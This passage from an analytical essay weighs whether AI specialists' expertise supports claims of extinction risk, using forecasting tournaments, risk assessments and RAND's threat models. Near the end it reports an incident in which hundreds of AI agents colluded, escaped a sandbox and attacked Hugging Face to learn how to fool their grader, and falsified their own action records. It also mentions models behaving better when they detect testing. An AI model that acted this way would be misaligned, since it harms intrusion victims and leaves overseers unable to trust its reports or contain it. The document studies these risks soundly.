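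Yudkowsky concluded that people should give up this style of reasoning, which goes too far. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had used it to estimate whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky had called his estimate ridiculous. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), agreeing that the pitfalls were real but saying he had allowed for them. He also pointed out that people routinely use the method to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and that it works much better for this than guessing the final figure. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a business can count how many customers dropped out at each stage last month, and nobody has such counts for AI. The steps are still useful because two people can use them to find where they disagree, even if neither should have much faith in the total.

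Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the best-known estimate of this kind. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
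4. Some of them will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith, a philosopher, put the overall chance at about 5 percent, then raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He called the original figure "highly-unstable" and subjective, and said he mainly hoped to lay out the arguments so that people could debate them productively. All six premises could be true without anyone dying, so his estimate doesn't require the biology in my invented table. It still depends on economics for the premise about incentives, on politics and security for the one about humanity losing power, and on a moral judgment for the last. Carlsmith supplied every number himself, which makes him a trespasser in Ballantyne's sense,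 but he did so openly, so a specialist in any of these fields can see which number to dispute.

### AI specialists outside their field

Some critics have recently asked AI specialists to respect expertise in other fields. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In April 2026, Business Today reported LeCun's reply that Amodei knew "absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market. LeCun told people, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me" on this topic, and said they should listen to economists who have spent their careers studying it.

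LeCun deserves credit for including himself. But the future of jobs also draws on more than one field. Economists know what looms and computers did to employment, but Amodei thinks AI will be a general substitute for human labour, which no earlier machine was. If he is right, past revolutions are a poor guide, and economists need someone to tell them what the machines will be able to do. LeCun's advice also applies to extinction. Whether an AI could take over depends on economies, governments and armies, which are as far outside his field as the labour market is, yet he has said that he has "zero concerns" about it.

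Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, tried to separate what Coxon was in a position to know from what he wasn't. Marcus defended him against people who called him an entry-level employee, and thought his account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe was worth having. For example, International Business Times reports that Coxon heard colleagues at Anthropic describe the next year or two as "crunch time", which he could report without knowing any biology. But Marcus saw less reason to think that people at these companies have broad knowledge of how the world works. He complained that those who predict doom imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing anything about war. He had never seen any of them explain carefully how a superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing every human.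 The best attempt he knew was in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and he found its explanation weak.

Some of the explanations that researchers gave reporters that month support him. In CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, Hinton imagined asking an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and the AI deciding that the best way is to get rid of people. Alex Turner imagined a business telling its AI to make as much money as possible, and the AI taking over with drone strikes and perhaps a plague. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon went from people connecting ChatGPT to their light bulbs to AI "doing God knows what" and producing something that could kill everyone. Hinton and Turner know a lot about how an AI might come to have a dangerous aim, but again nobody explained how the killing would work.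 A television interview is a bad place for a detailed account of a plague, and there are good reasons not to publish one, but listeners can't give much weight to details they haven't been shown when they judge whether an AI could kill everyone.

Steven Pinker had made a broader version of this complaint in a 2023 dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania, and he returned to the subject in 2026. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he says that discussions of the threat are "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, sociology, the history of technology and even "real AI". He thinks people start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another, which "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain".

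Pinker is right that errors build up, but they can build up in both directions. If each of the four numbers in the table could be half or twice its stated value, with probabilities capped at 1, the answer could be anywhere from 0.03 percent to 4.8 percent, which is too wide a range to support much confidence in either a high or a low estimate.

There is some evidence that knowing today's AI well doesn't settle the dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to pick out the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about current facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, largely agreed about the present technology but disagreed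 about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts. Still, if these two are typical, teaching either side more about how current models work won't bring them together. Across all the topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions did depend on more premises than optimistic ones, as Pinker would expect, but only slightly more (an average of 5.85, compared with 5.47).

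Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to rate only the risks within their own areas, much as Ballantyne would advise. They acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they have chosen to study. Someone also has to combine the separate answers, and that person will be judging risks that are nearly all outside their own expertise.

If nobody masters every step, the demand for expertise counts against confident reassurance as much as against alarm. It is a weaker objection to modest worry than to a confident view on either side. The member of parliament who thinks the risk is too high to ignore can hold that view without being sure of any step, as long as she finds no good reason to think that one of them is nearly impossible.

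Someone offering reassurance has one advantage, though, because a chain of events leading to extinction fails if any step does. A computer scientist who could show that dangerously capable AI will never exist wouldn't need to know anything about plagues, while a person who is sure of catastrophe has to be sure of every step on at least one route to it. Bentley tried to show that such AI will never exist with his three laws and failed. LeCun can't make this argument, because he thinks machines may reach human intelligence and is trying to build them. Marcus can make it for his claim about 2030, since he doesn't expect superintelligence soon, but not for later dates, because he presumes it will come eventually. His reassurance therefore depends on his forecast of how fast AI will improve, which computer scientists have been making predictions about for decades.

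## Have specialists predicted AI better than other people?

On the few questions whose answers are known so far, AI specialists have predicted slightly better than other skilled forecasters, though both groups expected much less progress than AI companies made. None of those questions was about extinction, and the specialists' advantage may not extend to it, because experience improves only some kinds of judgment.

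### When experience makes people good judges

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' hunches are often wrong. Another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied people whose hunches are often right, such as fire commanders who can sense that a burning house is about to collapse. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together in 2009, but they agreed about most things.

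They concluded that experience produces reliable judgment under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that certain signs tend to come before certain outcomes, and the judge must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for newborns have both, and some can spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive. Stock pickers lack the first, because a reliable public sign that a share will rise would already have raised its price. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would do, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

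Most professionals meet the conditions for some of their tasks but not for others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts and much worse at noticing fraud. AI researchers probably have fractionated expertise too. When a researcher debugs a model, she changes something, runs it again and soon sees whether the fault has gone. The same faults keep coming back, so after a few years her hunches about them should be very good, and outsiders have good reason to trust them.

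Forecasting next year's models is harder. Larger models trained on more data have tended to do better, which gives forecasters some regularity to work from, but they have to wait a year for feedback. Someone with a twenty-year career has had at most twenty tries, and the methods changed several times along the way. We should expect her to have some skill, but less than a nurse has in her own work.

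A forecast of extinction meets neither condition. Nobody has seen the signs that come before an AI catastrophe, and forecasters can't get useful feedback, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who take knowledge that works for one purpose and apply it to another with the same confidence. A researcher who is right about faulty code every day might feel equally sure about whether AI will kill everyone.

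Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. The head of an AI company who predicts rapid progress and then spends billions of dollars to bring it about is in a slightly similar position. His forecasts may come true without showing that he would be good at predicting things he doesn't control.

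### Political experts and dates for AI

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters comes from politics. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to wonder what the word "expert" meant in the 1980s, when he noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over many years and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained people who read newspapers.

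Kahneman and Klein blame poor forecasts more on the difficulty of forecasting than on the experts. They point out that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao could all have been female, in which case the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody could say how.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported AI Impacts' first survey of researchers, addressed the worry that AI experts might forecast as poorly as political experts. It granted that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation and that nobody can foresee a particular breakthrough. But it argued that progress over longer periods has been impressively regular in several technologies, including computer hardware and solar energy, and that AI experts might be able to use similar trends. This is a good argument about predicting what AI systems will be able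 to do, but not about predicting whether they will take power from people, because that depends on governments, companies and wars, which Tetlock's experts were bad at predicting.

For several years there seemed to be direct evidence that AI experts have no special insight into their own field. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that the experts contradicted one another, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed. They also reported that experts and non-experts both most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away.

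Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Several people, including Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good, were therefore counted as experts on one occasion and non-experts on another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

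Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers, 47 percent for futurists and 13 percent for everyone else. The samples are small, however, and the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was larger than the gap between other AI researchers and everyone else. That may be because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career building it. The figures can't show which group was more accurate, since many of the predicted dates are still in the future.

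Critics sometimes joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers still predict this way. Their median date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, or from 45 years away to 24. They were therefore not repeating the same number, but 24 years is within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious.

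### Moonshine and the scorecard

People who worry about AI often tell a story about Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The speech annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who read about it in *The Times* in London. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom that absorbs one neutron releases two, which can then set off more atoms, and so on. Less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

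The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about his own subject, but not how often this happens. People remember Rutherford's dismissal because it was wrong, and they rarely tell stories about the physicists who were right to dismiss perpetual motion machines. Szilard was also a physicist, so the story doesn't show an outsider predicting better than specialists. Unlike Rutherford's other critics, he had a mechanism, which is what Andrew Ng was asking for.

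Examples of specialists who expected too much are just as easy to find. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Hinton's prediction as a miss, along with three of the four other predictions it had settled by September. But the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so it tends to leave out careful ones.

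A fairer way to judge an individual is to score all the predictions he wrote down in advance. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Few people on either side of the dispute have done anything similar.

The scorecard is still weak evidence that Brooks is right about existential risk. He made many predictions that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. He said, for example, that before 2048 nobody would build a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. Most new technologies arrive late, so a sceptic can score well this way without much insight into AI. Brooks also scores his own predictions. He predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would come between 2023 and 2027 and that somebody was already working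 on it. He later gave himself credit for large language models, which arrived on time but are a kind of deep learning.

### The 2022 tournament

To find out whether specialists predict better than other people, someone has to put the same questions to both. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022, when 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median answers:

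| Outcome | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Their expectation that AI would advance faster explains only part of the difference. When a survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters who replied raised their median from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the specialists raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent.

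Unlike the experts, the superforecasters have a track record, which is a reason to side with them, but they earned it mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. Even on such questions, it is less certain than it sounds that they beat experts. A commenter in the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* points out that the study usually cited for this claim combined the two groups' forecasts by different methods, which may account for the difference.

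The experts in the tournament were also an unusual sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, while only a fifth of the superforecasters did, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

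Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The people who were best at this gave lower estimates of the risk. That would favour the superforecasters if people with this skill were also more accurate about the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been debating for years. They were no better than the specialists at predicting what the specialists thought.

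Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed on questions where being wrong would never embarrass them. One participant's simpler explanation was that comment threads are a bad way to discuss anything complicated. The institute addressed this problem in a 2023 follow-up, described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI read, wrote and talked on video calls, but they remained very far apart.

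Superforecasters and specialists in the original tournament did agree on the top spending priority. Hadshar and the institute found that both groups would give AI more of an extra $10,000 for preventing existential catastrophes than any other danger. So even people who put the chance of extinction at well under 1 percent thought it was worth trying to reduce.

### What had happened by 2025

Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On the questions about AI, almost everyone had underestimated progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across that result and those of three tests of mathematics, general knowledge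 and reading, the specialists had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

This is the best evidence so far that specialists know something useful about where AI is going. It is not very strong, because a single burst of progress in language models probably caused all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The specialists may also just have been optimistic about technology in general, which would make them look right about any technology that advanced quickly. The superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the specialists had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the specialists did so by more.

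Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the bottom of the tournament. This supports the expertise argument against people like our member of parliament, at least for short-term questions. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Like Brooks, the first rule does well because most of the things people ask about don't happen within any short period.

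People can forecast AI reasonably well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts from a survey with the year's results. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected the best system to score 40 percent, and it scored 40.7. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60 percent, and the result was 72.6. They made one large error, which is a little worrying because they underestimated one of the more dangerous abilities. On a test of hacking skills, they expected 62 percent, and the best system reached 82.

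The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of several hundred experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its first reports, summarised in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), found few differences between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts, and no systematic differences between professions. If technical knowledge of AI made a large difference to people's forecasts, one would expect the computer scientists' forecasts to differ from the economists'. Such knowledge may make little difference, or the economists may have already taken the computer scientists' views into account.

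By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect advances in AI slightly sooner than experts did. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. For AGI, defined here as an affordable system that beats most top professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century.

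AI nearly reached the level in one of the panel's end-of-year forecasts within three weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system could manage tasks of about an hour and a half at the success rate used in the forecast. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, slightly below both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. Both groups had also underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament, so anyone relying on their dates should allow for things happening sooner.

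### Being right about capability and right about catastrophe

Someone who correctly predicted that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics could still be wrong that it will kill everyone, because the mathematics forecast is only about capability, the first of the four steps to extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. Both the worried and the unworried included good forecasters. If the most accurate forecasters had shared a view of extinction, that would have been a reason, though not a decisive one, to adopt it.

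AI itself may soon be the best forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. But when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if some other event happened first, they did significantly worse. Nobody knows how much of their skill carries over to very unusual questions, such as those about extinction.

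More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but even in 2100 we would have little evidence about who was right on extinction. The superforecasters gave a 99.62 percent chance that AI would not have caused extinction by then, and the AI specialists gave 97 percent. If humanity survives, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. Forecasts of smaller, more specific disasters would be much easier to score, because some of those disasters will happen and people will be alive to record them.

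## What do specialists contribute when a particular danger is assessed?

Specialists are far more useful on a narrow question than on the question of extinction. A virologist, unlike most of us, can tell whether a chatbot's answer about a virus is correct. So a defender of the expertise argument would do better to argue that an estimate of a specific danger deserves trust only if people with the right skills did the work behind it than to tell outsiders not to worry. I think this version of the argument is correct, and it also applies to claims that a danger is small.

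### The steps of a risk assessment

A risk assessment is a structured estimate of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and how well safeguards work. Suppose an AI company wants to know whether its new model would help a small group make a biological weapon.

The company first has to define the harm. "Helping with biology" is too broad, because the model also helps students and doctors. The company might choose an attack that kills more than a thousand people. An epidemiologist can say what sort of outbreak gets that large and how soon hospitals would notice it. A generalist is likely to pick the worst thing she can imagine, or something so vague that no test result could count for or against it.

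The next step is the threat model, an account of how an attack would happen. Writing one takes both people who have studied real attackers and biologists who know which parts of the work are difficult. These specialists can correct generalists, who tend to assume that the difficult part is finding the information. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological weapons still failed. If attackers mostly fail for lack of practical skill, an AI model adds little to the danger by reciting textbooks and more by troubleshooting experiments.

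The company then tests what the model can do. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends having measurement specialists and subject experts design such tests together. The measurement specialists work out how to sample and score the answers, while the subject experts identify realistic risks and decide what a proper answer would be. Even the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change the result. A generalist who hears that a model passed a virology exam may conclude that it could guide a beginner through laboratory work. Rodney Brooks warned about this mistake when he distinguished performance from competence. A better test would give some beginners the model and others only the internet, set both groups a harmless laboratory task, and compare their results.

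People skilled at breaking safeguards should be the ones to test them. Anthropic warns that people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. A generalist might type in a few alarming requests, see the model refuse them all, and conclude too soon that the safeguards work.

Finally, somebody has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose analysts expect one serious attempt every ten years, or a 10 percent chance each year. An attempt has a 1 percent chance of success without the model and a 5 percent chance with its full help, and the safeguards keep three groups out of four from getting that help. The average chance of success is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 percent, which makes the annual risk 0.2 percent. Without the model it would be 0.1 percent, so the model adds 0.1 percentage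 points a year.

The model accounts for only half of the 0.2 percent annual risk, because the other half was there already. A security specialist would also realize immediately that the safeguards' success rate of three out of four could fall. If one person finds a way around the safeguards and posts it online, they may stop nobody, in which case the annual risk rises to 0.5 percent.

Most of the people in this example are not AI researchers. The epidemiologist has never trained a language model, and Brooks's complaint that Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees "don't work in AI themselves" would apply to her too.

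### RAND's three routes to extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to write threat models for human extinction from AI. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led the 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out. They then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They didn't estimate how likely any of these was.

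The team judged nuclear war the least likely to kill everyone. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they thought the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. This is a good example of specialists correcting the assumption, common even among people who don't worry about AI, that a full nuclear war would end humanity.

The team could not rule out pathogens as a cause of extinction, but thought they would have trouble killing everyone. If a disease infected everyone alive and killed 99.99 percent of them, more than 800,000 people would survive. Some would be in isolated places, and an AI trying to cause extinction would have to find them.

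People have reported the study's findings on climate in opposite ways. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change among the unlikely routes to extinction, while Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says RAND found extinction by geoengineering plausible. Both are partly right. Vermeer thought people could survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and he thought a few hundred million tonnes of them might leave nowhere habitable. The world produces more plastic than that each year. To cause extinction this way, an AI would have to get the gases made without anyone stopping it.

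In all three scenarios, the AI would need to aim for human extinction, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running once there was nobody left to maintain it. Power stations don't run for long without people, so an AI that killed everyone too early would lose its own power supply.

The Breakthrough Journal essay, written by two people who say they have no special knowledge of AI, points out something odd in the RAND study. The study ruled out nuclear extinction because there are too few warheads, yet it allowed that an AI might secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet. The same AI might also be able to make more warheads. RAND could answer that governments watch for bomb-making materials much more closely than for industrial gases. Even so, its verdict on nuclear war depends on how many weapons exist now, and readers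 without technical training could notice this by carefully comparing the two chapters.

The study also looked at the methods separately, though an attacker could combine them, and it couldn't cover a method that nobody has thought of. Andrew Ng had asked for a mechanism, and RAND describes two that its team could not dismiss. Neither helps much in deciding whether a future AI would have the aim.

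### Khlaaf on borrowed words

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who used to assess systems for nuclear plants and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In her 2023 paper *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, she argues that AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods.

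Safety engineers define a hazard as something that could lead to harm, and a risk as the combination of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They always assess safety for a particular system in a particular place. AI developers often use "safety" to mean that a model does what people intend or has good values. But a machine can do exactly what its designers intended and still kill someone, because they intended the wrong thing or forgot that a person might be standing behind it.

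Khlaaf proposes borrowing an idea from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions a system is meant to work in. If a car is meant to drive only on dry motorways in daylight, engineers can list what could go wrong there and test for it. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limits. Its maker sells it for tutoring, legal research and programming, so nobody can produce anything like a complete list of its hazards.

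This is a strong argument against a company that calls its model safe because it scored well on some tests. It doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated, since a system whose hazards nobody can list might be more dangerous than it looks. Khlaaf doesn't use it to support fears of extinction, which she thinks distract from harms that AI already causes.

Her methods are also limited because engineers developed most of them for parts that wear out and operators who make mistakes. AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. In that respect, assessing an AI agent is more like checking a bank for dishonest employees than checking a reactor for rust.

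The Breakthrough Journal essay makes the related complaint that "misalignment" is incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to one that disobeys instructions by hacking a website. Some people do use the word that loosely, but they don't need to. The obedient model is a case of misuse, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments about misalignment and weapons.

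### Narayanan and Kapoor on the missing numbers

Even a careful assessment must end with a number, or at least a word like "low". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate and rejected all of them.

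The most familiar way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing because it has records of thousands of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and there isn't one for extinction by AI. Counting the species that humans have wiped out suggests a high risk, while counting the technologies that have wiped out humans suggests none, and neither group is much like AI.

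A well-tested theory can take the place of past cases. Astronomers can work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, even if nothing like it ever has, because they know the laws of motion. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

That leaves the judgment of forecasters, who have no record of being right about comparable events. Such a record would make their judgment useful, but it would be very hard to build. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to an event whose real chance is 1 in 10,000, her forecast will nearly always look accurate, because the event almost never happens. Scoring her on elections doesn't solve this, since people who can tell a 40 percent chance from a 60 percent chance may still be unable to tell one in a hundred from one in a million.

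I find this convincing as an objection to putting a p(doom) into a cost-benefit calculation. But engineers have made useful estimates of disasters too rare to count. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It broke the accident down into failed pumps, stuck valves and operator mistakes, many of which did have records. Three years later, reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had badly understated its uncertainty, though they thought well of its method. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a stuck valve and operator mistakes. The study had included both kinds of failure, so it was a good guide to what could go wrong even though its estimate was shaky.

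Something similar could work for parts of the AI problem, because researchers can measure how often an agent breaks its instructions or how often a monitor catches it. They can't yet measure how a much more capable agent would behave, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right about the final figure.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that make sense only if one particular estimate of the risk is correct. They don't say that the risk is zero, and their argument doesn't imply that it is tiny, because if nobody can defend an estimate of 10 percent, nobody can defend one of 0.01 percent either. A government that does nothing until it gets a reliable number has also made a choice.

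### The Hugging Face incident

Specialists had a real event to examine after the break-in of July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It also used AI to work out much of what had happened.

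Yann LeCun blames badly built containment, and the Breakthrough Journal essay also describes the agents' sandbox as poorly secured. Specialists have little to dispute on this point, because the agents were supposed to be unable to reach one another or the outside world, and they reached both.

The evidence is against LeCun's other claim, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". It comes from two employees of METR, which tests AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn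 how the program that would mark their work operated, so that they could fool it.

In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in anyway, because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some even ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the others could learn something. That is hard to describe as following instructions, since OpenAI had asked each agent to complete its own task. LeCun could reply that some of these agents had little to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or already expected to be disqualified. That would explain some of the sacrifices, but nobody had asked the agents to make them.

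Other findings by Wijk and colleagues make the episode less frightening than it sounds. The agents were very interested in falsifying the records of their own actions, but in every case the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated marker, not people. About 7 percent of the records evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small.

A security engineer will want a better sandbox, and an alignment researcher will want to know why hundreds of agents went along with something they had recognised as wrong. OpenAI needs both kinds of work. Even a sandbox that had contained the agents wouldn't have changed what they were inclined to do, and companies now let agents work in places that can't be sandboxed, such as their customers' computer systems.

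LeCun might not accept the investigators as neutral. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an interview in which LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". They may, but LeCun runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI. The way to settle the matter is to look at the transcripts, and OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand of them.

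The investigators could not establish where the inclination came from. They concentrated on a single week in July, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The Breakthrough Journal essay says confidently that training had rewarded cheating whenever nobody noticed it. That explanation is plausible, but testing it takes more access than the investigators had. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outsiders doing such work need to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, someone would also retrain a model with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour disappears.

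### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies now publish assessments of their own models, and METR has become one of the main organisations that check them. METR's own pilot, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

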